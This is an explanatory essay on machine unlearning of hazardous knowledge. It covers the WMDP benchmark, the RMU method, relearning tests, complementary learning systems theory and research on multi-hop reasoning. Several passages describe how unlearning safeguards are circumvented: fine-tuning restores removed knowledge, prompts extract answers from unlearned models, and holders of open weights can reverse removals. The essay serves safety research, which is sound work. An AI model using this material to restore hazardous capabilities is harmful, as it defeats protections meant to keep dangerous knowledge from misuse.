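# Would separating stored knowledge from reasoning make the removal of hazardous knowledge durable?

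## How language models hold knowledge, and how it is removed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove chosen knowledge. It began as a response to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Researchers now also apply it to hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pick up such information from their training text. Developers can train a model to stop showing it, but further training often brings it back. One proposed remedy is to keep facts and reasoning in different parts of the system, so that a developer can delete the part with the hazardous facts and leave the rest working. Judging that proposal requires some understanding of how a model holds facts and what counts as removing them.

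### Weights, layers and training

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that multiply and combine the signals running through the network. A standard model has these weights but nothing like a list of facts, so saying that it knows the capital of France means little more than that its weights together give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is".

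Training sets the weights. The developer starts from random numbers, runs text through the model, and measures how much probability the model gave to each token that in fact came next. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, write the resulting loss on a text x as

L(x; θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

where θ stands for the weights, and the term after the logarithm is the probability of the token at position t, given all the tokens before it. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the sum, and a confident mistake adds a lot. An algorithm, gradient descent, then works out which way to move each weight to make the loss smaller, moves them all slightly, and repeats with fresh text. The long first run of this, pretraining, covers hundreds of billions of tokens or far more. Nobody decides which weights take up which document. Each document nudges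 a great many weights, and each weight takes nudges from a great many documents, which is why removing a fact is harder than deleting a row from a database.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. The model represents each token as a hidden state, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that each block revises in turn. A block has two main parts, an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens. In "Marie Curie was born in", for example, it can carry information about the name to the last word, where the model has to predict a city. The MLP layer processes each token separately, and researchers think that much factual recall happens there. In the models that Ataee and Triantafillou studied, each block has four weight matrices in its attention layer and three in its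 MLP layer.

Some models split the MLP layers further. In a mixture-of-experts model, each such layer becomes a set of smaller networks, the "experts", of which only a few run for any given token. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe the mechanism. A small component called the router multiplies the token's hidden state x by a matrix of its own to get one score per expert. The K experts with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is their weighted sum:

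y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), over the K chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is a weight that depends on that expert's score. Ordinary training does not assign a subject to each expert, and hazardous and general knowledge end up mixed across them. All tokens also pass through the same attention layers, and through the same first and last layers, which convert tokens to hidden states and back. Still, each expert is a separate block of weights that an engineer can add or delete individually, so experts are an obvious candidate for a removable part.

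Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data. It uses the same kind of algorithm as pretraining but a tiny fraction of the compute. Developers fine-tune to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and users do it to adapt a model to their own work. Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning.

### Knowledge and reasoning

Here, knowledge means specific facts, and reasoning means procedures that apply across facts. For example, knowledge includes the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Working out its age in 1998 takes subtraction, a procedure that works for any pair of years. If a model keeps knowledge and reasoning in different places, a developer can remove the date and leave the ability to subtract intact.

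Much of what a language model does falls between pure recitation and pure reasoning. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) puts verbatim recitation at one end of this range, and tests for it by giving a model 64 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 48 exactly. Factual recall is closer to reasoning, because a model that has memorized "Paris is the capital of France" can use that fact in sentences that were not in its training data. Arithmetic is further from recitation in that a sum may be new, but the model may have memorized the rules and basic results it relies on. Logical inference is closest to pure reasoning, in which a model would work everything out afresh.

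Hazardous knowledge also ranges from facts to procedures. The name of a pathogen is a fact, but knowing how to rescue a failed experiment or read a program for weaknesses is at least partly procedural. Removing only facts would therefore leave some hazardous knowledge behind.

### A proxy for hazardous knowledge

A thorough public test of hazardous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures it by proxy. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. Of these, 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000, on topics that lead up to the dangerous material or are closely related to it. Experts removed any they judged sensitive.

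Li and colleagues kept 122 of the discarded biology questions private and tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on them before and after unlearning. Both times, the model did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, although it comes from one small model in one domain.

Li and colleagues take a low WMDP score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score does not prove danger to them, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. A model can also gain points without the knowledge by exploiting the multiple-choice format. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore discarded every question that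 three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

About 880 of the cybersecurity questions require the model to work out what a piece of code does or what a captured network packet contains, which mostly takes procedural skill. A method that removed only facts and left reasoning intact might therefore barely lower the score on these questions. If a method lowers that score to chance, it may have damaged more than facts.

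Models have meanwhile improved on the test. In 2024, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the biology questions, and GPT-4, then among the strongest models, scored 82.2%. Jin and colleagues measured 83.2% for a version of Qwen3.5, which anyone can download.

### Unlearning after training: the example of RMU

Post-hoc unlearning edits the weights of a model that has already finished training. The developer needs a forget set, which is text whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is text on which the model should still perform well. The crudest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set, and it easily ruins the model's command of ordinary text. Along with WMDP, Li and colleagues published a gentler method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which later researchers use as a standard baseline.

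RMU works on hidden states partway up the stack and leaves the output words out of its loss. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to minimize the sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h_new − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_new is a token's hidden state at one chosen block in the copy being trained, and h_old is its hidden state at the same block in the frozen copy. The vector u points in a random direction, which the developer draws once and keeps fixed. The number c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain term.

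The forget term pushes the hidden states of hazardous text toward c·u, a large vector with no meaning. The later blocks have weights suited to the hidden states of normal text, so they produce nonsense from this vector. Dang, Pham and colleagues showed theoretically that steering the hidden states this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The retain term penalizes any change in the hidden states of harmless text, so that the model continues to handle it as before.

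An earlier version of RMU steered hidden states in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the direction did not matter and that the benefit came from making the hidden states larger, so they switched to a random direction. RMU therefore disrupts the processing of text that resembles the forget set, rather than finding and erasing the facts. It changes only the MLP weights in three neighboring blocks.

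Unlearning looks impressive on the benchmark. The forget set consisted of biology papers and passages about offensive security from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. MMLU, in the table below, is an exam covering 57 subjects, including virology and computer security.

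| Accuracy before → after RMU (%) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

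The last two rows show the side effects. Scores on introductory virology, which the developer would want to keep, fell to chance or near it in two of the three models. Part of the reason is that the retain set was general Wikipedia text. RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, but such a retain set does nothing to protect the neighboring subject. Ataee and Triantafillou found the same spillover in the weights of another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much RMU changed the sensitivity of the loss to each weight, and found a shift of about 7% for hazardous text, 6% for harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% for unrelated text. The first two figures are hard to tell apart given the margins of error.

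A low score does not show whether the knowledge is gone. A model that lacked the facts could still get 46% on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so a score of 31% looks more like disruption than missing knowledge. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested the unlearned Zephyr-7B released by Li and colleagues and got 14.6%, well below chance. They counted a failure to answer as wrong, whereas Li and colleagues took whichever of the four letters the model rated most likely. On the questions it did answer, the model was right 39% of the time.

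Li and colleagues had a better argument that RMU removes knowledge. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's hidden states, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that information can be in the weights without appearing in the hidden states, where a probe could find it. They also note that people have extracted answers from RMU models with clever prompts, even though the probes failed. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU, which changes only three blocks, may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

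### What counts as durable

A relearning test is a more direct check. A researcher fine-tunes the model after the removal and measures how much of the knowledge returns and how much data and computing this takes. Removal is durable if it persists under such fine-tuning. Any claim of durability needs to specify a limit on data and computing, because a model can be taught anything with unlimited amounts of both. The tests in use vary greatly in severity, mostly depending on what the fine-tuning data contains.

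The mildest test fine-tunes the model on text unrelated to the removed subject. Doshi and Cooper Stickland trained their unlearned models on ordinary web pages for up to 1,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes on a single chip, and then repeated the WMDP questions. Ordinary web pages teach next to nothing about specialist virology, so if a model can answer the questions again after such training, as the models largely could here, the knowledge was still in its weights. Because the test is so mild, passing it is only a minimum requirement for a removal method.

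Deeb and Roger designed a harder test, in which the researcher has some of the removed facts and tries to recover the others. They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157, applied unlearning to all five, fine-tuned the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The facts have to be independent, like the years of unrelated historical events, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the rest. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP first because some of its questions draw on the same information and others test skills. Since all five parts were unlearned in the same way, training on four should restore access to the fifth if unlearning only blocked access, but it cannot bring back the fifth if unlearning erased it.

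They also give a strict definition of what the test is after. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and that the training data had said so. If unlearning has truly removed the date, the final weights should not be predictably different in that world. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information, which measures how much one could learn about Y by examining the weights. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. And the test can prove the presence of information more easily than its absence: high accuracy on the fifth part shows that something stayed, but low accuracy might mean only that the researcher did not fine-tune well enough.

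The most severe test fine-tunes the model on a large amount of text about the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of scientific text related to the WMDP biology questions, training for up to 10,000 steps. Text like this contains many of the answers, so a rise in the score no longer shows that knowledge had stayed in the weights, because the model may have learned the subject anew. The test instead measures how much training it takes to restore the knowledge, and that amount means little without something to compare it with.

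Researchers want to compare an unlearned model with one that never had the data. The reference in early work on unlearning was a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Such a model holds nothing from the forget set, so it shows how quickly the material can be learned with no prior knowledge of it. If an unlearned model learns the material much faster, the difference measures what the unlearning left behind. Deeb and Roger complain that tests of relearning speed usually lack a reliable baseline of this kind. The baseline is missing because it is expensive to train. O'Brien and colleagues did train such models, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data, but few developers would repeat all of pretraining to provide a baseline for the largest models.

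Even a retrained model is a perfect standard only for what *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls "untraining", which is reversing the effect of particular documents. The paper uses "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior of which the forget set is just a sample, and hazardous knowledge requires this broader removal. A model retrained without a thousand papers on a virus could still learn the same facts from another paper or a textbook. What the retrained model still knows therefore depends on how thoroughly its training data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to filter too much rather than too little, and their strictest version dropped about 8% of all pretraining documents.

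How much durability matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that offers a model only through an online service can screen its inputs and outputs. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply unlearning again afterwards, before deploying it. Li and colleagues therefore excluded relearning from their threat model, but they acknowledge that a malicious user can easily restore the information when the weights are public. No company can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a determined group can work on its copy indefinitely. Many of those who undo a removal may do so unintentionally. Jin and colleagues note that people routinely fine-tune open-weight models after release, so they require a removal to survive ordinary fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months, so a hazardous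 ability that first appeared behind a company's safeguards could be available for download within about a year.

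## The case for separate stores

Giving specific facts their own store has a precedent in neuroscience. Researchers trying to explain memory loss arrived at complementary learning systems theory, a well-developed argument that a learner needs two stores.

### Why one network is not enough

The theory begins with a weakness of simple neural networks. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) illustrates it with a standard memory experiment. People learn a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel and table–street, and then a second list that gives the same first words new partners, such as locomotive–banana and table–basket. They forget part of the first list, but even when they know the second one well, they can still recall more than half of the original pairs. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and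 Cohen gave the task to a small network, with an extra input indicating which list a question was about. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. McCloskey and Cohen named this catastrophic interference.

A toy network with three weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose that the right answer for "table" is +1 on the first list and −1 on the second, and that the network computes its answer as

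answer = w_table + w_list

where both lists use w_table, and w_list is a separate weight for each list. All three weights start at zero. Training on the first list raises the two weights in use equally, to 0.5 each, which gives +1. Training on the second list then starts from 0.5 + 0 and has to reach −1, so it lowers w_table and the second list's weight by 0.75 each, to −0.25 and −0.75. The second list is now right, but the answer for the first has fallen from 1 to −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, because training moved a weight that both lists needed. If the lists had alternated from the beginning, training would have settled on 0 for the word, +1 for the first list and −1 for the second, and both answers would be right.

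McClelland and colleagues tested this mixing, which they call interleaved learning, on a network that already knew some facts about plants and animals. When they trained it only on the fact that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly, it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as if they had these traits too. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, the network learned more slowly but with very little interference with what it already knew.

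Another solution is to give each item its own weights so that there is no overlap, but overlap also lets a network generalize. McClelland and colleagues taught the same kind of network only one fact about sparrows, that they are birds. The network already knew about robins and canaries, and it gave the right answers about sparrows for the properties those two birds share. It could do this because it had learned to represent all three birds by similar patterns, which used the same weights. Without the overlap, it would have had to learn these properties separately for sparrows.

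A single network that learns specifics quickly therefore damages what it already knows, while one that keeps specifics apart loses the benefit of what they have in common. According to the theory, the brain avoids this trade-off by using two systems.

### Two learning systems in the brain

The slow system is the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Its connections change a little with each experience, and it represents similar things with overlapping patterns of activity, so it gradually learns the structure that experiences share. The fast system centers on the hippocampus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe and can store a single event after one or a few exposures.

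The hippocampus avoids interference by giving similar experiences distinct codes, a process called pattern separation. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) shows this with ten units that each respond only to a particular combination of inputs. Two input patterns that overlap by 60% each turn on three units, only one of which they share, so the overlap falls to 33%. Having few neurons active at once also reduces overlap. If each memory uses a random fraction s of the neurons, two memories will on average share a fraction s of their active neurons. In the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that does most of the separating, s is about 0.5 to 1%, compared with 7 to 10% in the entorhinal cortex, which passes signals from the neocortex to the hippocampus.

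During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent memories. Recordings from rodents show this replay running at about twenty times the original speed, and rats remember less when researchers disrupt it. According to the theory, each replay changes the neocortex slightly, and because replays of one event are interleaved with other material, the neocortex learns safely. Eventually it can produce the memory without the hippocampus. This transfer is called consolidation, and it is why McClelland and colleagues describe the hippocampus as a teacher as well as a store.

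Much of the evidence comes from amnesia. In the 1950s, surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterward, HM could barely form new memories of events and had lost many from the weeks and months before the operation, but older memories and general intelligence seemed intact. In some severe cases of this kind, the memory loss extends back 15 years or more. Animal experiments make it unlikely that the older memories survived because they had been stronger all along. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning performed no better than chance, while rats that had the same damage later did much better. Memories that were only fading would not improve with time, so their form or location must have changed.

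Two stores also work in software, at least on a small scale. *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (Jun, Marupudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to reproduce handwritten digits, two of the ten digits at a time. After this training, a separate classifier recognized 67.75% of the digits the network drew. Adding a fast memory that stored compressed examples and replayed them during later training raised this to 89.71%, not far below the 95.55% of a network that saw all ten digits from the beginning.

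### From two stores to lasting deletion

All this work is about learning without forgetting. The case for separation turns it into an argument about forgetting on purpose:

1. In an ordinary model, facts share weights with general ability. Unlearning strong enough to destroy the facts would damage the ability too, so developers settle for milder edits, which leave much of the information in the weights.
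2. Fine-tuning makes this leftover information usable again, which is why unlearning reverses.
3. If the hazardous facts were in a store of their own and nowhere else, a developer could delete the whole store at little cost to general ability.
4. Fine-tuning would then have no leftover information to work on.
5. So the deletion would last until someone supplied the facts afresh.

The case of the patient HM makes it look feasible to remove knowledge without damaging reasoning. An operation on one part of his brain took away many recent memories and left his intelligence apparently intact, which is roughly the result a developer would want when removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

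The argument also promises more than any relearning test can. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal requires that the final weights carry no information about the removed answer. Call the main network's weights R, the store S and a hazardous answer Y. Deleting S leaves only R, so the removal is complete if I(R; Y) = 0. Now let someone fine-tune R on data D, by any procedure f. A basic result of information theory says that processing cannot create information about Y that was not in the inputs:

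I(f(R, D); Y) ≤ I(R, D; Y)

If R and D together carry no information about Y, the right-hand side is zero, and no amount of computation can recover the answer. A relearning test, by contrast, can only show that a removal lasted through a certain number of training steps.

The guarantee depends on the words "and nowhere else" in premise 3. A model with a working separate store could still learn the same facts in its main weights, and then deleting the store would achieve little. The defender of separation has to show that R can learn to reason without also learning Y.

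### The cognitive core and the external memory

Two proposals from AI researchers assume that knowledge can be separated from reasoning, although both aim to improve reasoning and neither is about hazardous knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, made one of them in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). Karpathy argues that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the network with knowledge, and it forms the circuits that let the network solve problems and learn from examples in its prompt. He thinks the knowledge is probably holding models back because they rely on it too much, and he wants researchers to find ways to remove some of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

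Karpathy's evidence is mostly anecdotal. While writing the code for a small chatbot, he replaced a standard routine for coordinating eight chips with his own, and the AI coding assistants kept trying to put the standard one back. He thought they remembered too much about how people usually do things.

A calculation Patel added suggests why a model might do better by looking facts up. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of weights per token. When the same model reads a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection and text in the prompt to working memory, and he notes that a model answers questions about a book much better with the chapter in front of it. This is a good reason to give a model a store of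 text, but it does not show that the model could do without the knowledge in its weights.

For their position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Han, Pari and colleagues gave language models easy programming tasks, such as printing a two-letter word or sorting five items, in two obscure programming languages, with the full rules in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1 did much better than the rest in the harder language, but even with ten worked examples it completed the sorting task only 1% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are out of date, but the researchers' explanation does not depend on them. They think next-token prediction teaches a model an algorithm together with the forms in which it usually appears, so that knowledge and reasoning become coupled.

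Their remedy combines a reasoning network with an external memory bank that would hold the knowledge. The network would learn from scratch by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, and would start with artificial tasks that use few symbols. It would see only a short stretch of text at a time, so it would have to learn when to read from and write to the memory. A developer would prepare the system for a new field by inserting that field's knowledge into the memory, and removing it should be just as simple.

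The paper's experiments support the training method better than the memory. On a small Go board, a program that learned by reinforcement alone won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated strong human players, and 92% when its opponent had to stay closer to that imitation. Han and colleagues outline the combination of memory and reasoning network only in pseudocode and report no trained system. The closest systems researchers have built are models with removable parts and models that read facts from a lookup store.

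Han and colleagues also discuss the view that knowledge and reasoning are inseparable. Someone who reads that a man's coffee was unbearably hot, "so he poured it into a…", will probably think of a porcelain cup before a metal one. It is hard to say whether this is a memory of what people usually do or an inference about hot metal. An agent that often repeats a task may also do well to store its conclusions instead of working them out again. Han and colleagues accept this and ask only that the agent have some way to separate knowledge from reasoning when it needs to reason in a new setting. That may be enough for general reasoning but not for deletion, because a reasoning network that stores useful conclusions in its own weights will keep them when the memory bank is deleted.

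### Where the analogy breaks down

Complementary learning systems theory supports this program less than it seems to. The theory separates fast learning of specifics from slow learning of shared structure, but the slow system holds knowledge and skills together. McClelland and colleagues assume that the neocortex keeps its knowledge "in the very neural circuits that carry out the tasks", which is close to the complaint about ordinary language models in premise 1. Kumaran and colleagues compare deep networks to the neocortex, since both learn gradually from many interleaved examples. If the comparison holds, a language model's weights, including the facts stored in them, correspond to the slow system, and the model has no counterpart to the hippocampus, the fast system.

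| | In the theory | In the proposal for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate store | Recent specifics, including new facts | All hazardous facts, old and new |
| Main network | Skills, shared structure and long-held facts | Reasoning and harmless knowledge |
| Movement between them | Replay gradually carries facts into the main network | Hazardous facts must never reach the main network |

The fast system also contributes to reasoning. People who have seen A paired with B, and B paired with C, can work out that A and C are linked, and the hippocampus plays a part in this. Kumaran and colleagues therefore soften the original division between the two systems. Their preferred explanation is that the hippocampus stores the two pairs as separate memories and links them only at recall, by feeding its output back in as a new cue. If so, each fact remains a distinct item that one could delete, which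 should still fit the case for separate stores. The rival explanation is that the hippocampus merges overlapping pairs when it stores them, and experiments have not yet shown which is correct.

Consolidation is a more serious difficulty. HM kept older memories because they no longer depended on the tissue that the surgeon removed. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on live television during a family reunion. The hippocampus at first stores both Armstrong's words and the party. If the person then recalls the words in many different settings, the neocortex comes to store the words because they are common to all these occasions, while the memory of the party may fade. Deleting the fast store would then fail to remove the fact, even though the incidental details had been lost.

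Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail moves from the hippocampus to the neocortex. On the standard view of consolidation, the neocortex ends up with the whole episode. The rival multiple trace theory holds that vivid recall of an event always needs the hippocampus, and that the neocortex keeps only general knowledge drawn from the event. The disagreement makes little difference for hazardous knowledge, because the general knowledge is the part that matters, and a person can follow a protocol without remembering when they read it.

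Acting early might help, but there can be little time to do it. In experiments that Kumaran and colleagues describe, rats took weeks to learn where in an arena to find food for each of six flavors, but then learned two new flavors from a single exposure each. When researchers removed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new places. New information that fits existing knowledge can enter the neocortex quickly, and Kumaran and colleagues now describe the neocortex as learning at a speed that depends on prior knowledge, instead of as simply slow. If artificial networks behave in the same way, a new fact about a pathogen might pass quickly into the main weights of a model that already contains a lot of biological knowledge. A computer simulation that Kumaran and colleagues cite supports this possibility. In it, a network of the kind in the penguin example learned facts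 that fitted its existing knowledge much faster than facts that conflicted with it.

An engineer could build the two stores without consolidation. The main network would then never learn from the store, and the condition I(R; Y) = 0 could still hold. But many people who want separate memories also want consolidation. Karpathy thinks current models are missing an equivalent of sleep, in which a day's experience passes into the weights. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose a core model with a separate long-term memory. The core would replay its stored memories from time to time and absorb what is useful. They argue that with a frozen core, the system cannot adapt when its surroundings change, and the store must either grow without limit or compress its contents and risk losing something important.

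Dorovatas and colleagues say the updates should teach the core to generalize, not just memorize. A defender might hope that this would keep hazardous facts out of the core. It would do less to keep out hazardous skills, since such updates would pass on general methods, such as how to rescue failed experiments. A developer could screen the memories before each update, but the durability of the deletion would then depend on the quality of the screening as well as on the separate store.

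### Can one network do both jobs?

Another challenge to the theory is that the brain may not need two systems. In predictive coding, a model of the neocortex, each layer of a network predicts the activity of the layer below and learns from its errors. Salvatori and colleagues found that such networks could reconstruct stored images from damaged copies better than the artificial memories that researchers often use to model the hippocampus. They suggested that the top layer of a single predictive network could play the role of the hippocampus. If they are right, the brain can store specifics in the same kind of dense, overlapping code as general knowledge, which weakens the theory's main reason for a separate store.

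In *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex*, Fontaine and Alexandre (2025) trained a three-layer predictive network on images of handwritten fours and sevens, then gave it the top half of a training image to complete. A network trained on only 64 images could recall them individually but did poorly on new ones. After training on about 10,000 images, the same design could still reproduce a complete image that it was shown, but its recall from a half image was much worse and seemed to reflect what the digits look like in general. Fontaine and Alexandre conclude that a dense network can hold only a limited number of individual examples, and that this is a reason to have a sparse second store.

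This is a fair reply on behalf of the theory, but the small size of Fontaine and Alexandre's network limits what it can show about language models. It had 35 units in its middle layer and two at the top, so it had little room for 10,000 separate images. Large language models have billions of weights, and they recite some passages of their training text word for word while also reasoning about new ones, so lack of space will not keep facts out of them. A separate store gives a model another place to look things up, but a developer who wants deletion to last still has to find a way to train the model that stops the main weights from learning the same facts.

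## Two doubts: shared machinery, and knowledge that can be put back

The case for separate stores can fail in two independent ways. A network may need facts inside the machinery it reasons with, so that the two can't be cleanly separated. Even if they can be, the removed knowledge may come back, because whoever holds the model can supply it again.

### Facts inside the reasoning circuit

The best evidence for shared machinery comes from two-hop questions, which take two facts to answer. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model needs the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. If the model writes out its steps, it can produce "Michelle" first and then retrieve her birth year. Otherwise, it has to combine the two facts in a single pass through its layers.

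In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied how a network does this. They trained small eight-block transformers on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, or 40,000 facts in total. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. They kept 2,000 of the facts out of the two-hop questions.

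After about 14,000 steps, the network had learned its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions had never exceeded 9.2%, even when it had practiced combining the facts involved. Accuracy on these questions approached 100% only after about fifty times as much training, a late change from memorizing to generalizing that researchers call "grokking". On questions that combined the 2,000 isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps, although the network could recall the facts individually.

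To find out why, Wang and colleagues translated hidden states from the middle of the stack into words, and swapped in hidden states from slightly different questions to see which ones the answer depended on. With familiar names in place of the invented entities, the trained network processes "Barack, wife, born in" as follows:

1. In blocks 1 to 5, the network looks up Barack's wife. After block 5, the hidden state at the token "wife" stands for Michelle.
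2. The hidden state at "born in" still stands for "born in" at this point, because the network has only just worked out whose birth year it needs.
3. In blocks 6 to 8, attention brings "Michelle" over to the last token, and these blocks look up Michelle's birth year. The final hidden state gives 1964.

The signal goes through the stack only once, from bottom to top, so blocks 6 to 8 cannot go back and use the facts in the lower blocks. They need their own copy of Michelle's birth year, in addition to the copy lower down. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) expresses the difference in symbols. With a single lookup function f, the answer would be

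f(f(Barack, wife), born in)

but an ordinary transformer may have to learn

f₂(f₁(Barack, wife), born in)

where f₁ and f₂ contain the same facts in different layers.

Two full copies of the single facts come to 80,000 items, still fewer than the 313,600 the network would have to store to memorize all the training data. Wang and colleagues think this is why the network eventually switches methods, since training favors the solution that stores less. The need for two copies also explains the zeros, because no training question used the 2,000 isolated facts in the second step, so the upper blocks never acquired them. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, confirmed this by keeping chosen facts out of the second step only. The network then failed on the questions that needed those facts in that step and did as well as before on the rest. Karmim, Martí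 and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found much the same with facts about people in ordinary sentences. A model could recall 97% of single facts and still never combine those about people whom the training text had not used in such combinations.

Wang and colleagues' result creates a problem for unlearning, though they do not discuss it. To remove Michelle's birth year, a developer would have to find it in two places, one of them inside the blocks that perform the second step of every such question. A fact that the training text uses in many kinds of reasoning may be stored in even more places.

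The same experiment also offers some support for separation. The upper blocks never held the 2,000 isolated facts, yet the network learned to reason almost perfectly with the other 38,000. The reasoning procedure therefore did not depend on any particular fact, even though it shared its blocks with many of them. If a developer could find every copy of a fact, deleting those copies might do little harm to general reasoning.

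Some kinds of reasoning do not need a second copy. When Wang and colleagues trained a network to judge which of two people is older, it looked up both ages in parallel in the lower blocks and compared them in the higher ones. It could then compare people whose ages had not been used in any training comparison.

### Using the same layers twice

Later researchers tried to get rid of the second copy by looping the signal through the same blocks, so that the second step can use the same stored facts as the first. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained a four-block network on the same kind of invented world. It learned to combine the isolated facts only when it made two or more passes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated this with real facts from Wikidata, a public database. Their looped networks correctly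 answered 62% to 66% of the questions in which both facts had only appeared alone.

Looping has not completely solved the problem. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, used a harder test in which the isolated facts concerned a separate group of 500 entities, and a looped network got only 8.3% right. Its first pass identified the intermediate entity almost with certainty, but in a form that the second pass could not use well. When they moved the hidden state from the first pass about halfway toward the entity's ordinary input code, accuracy rose to nearly 100% without further training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that such experiments usually train a network to predict only the answer. When they trained a looped network on every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell,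 although it could still recall both facts.

Storing facts twice therefore seems to result from the usual design, not from a requirement of reasoning. A looped network comes closer to having a single store, which should make deletion simpler. But the same weights both hold its facts and combine them, so it doesn't provide the separate store that the defender wants.

Large models have become much better at answering multi-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, found that GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right this way and the newer Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimated from an informal test of 24 questions that GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol, and suspects that looping is part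 of the reason. A model that did this with an ordinary stack of layers, without looping, would presumably store many facts more than once, and a developer would have to delete every copy.

### Where facts and procedures come from

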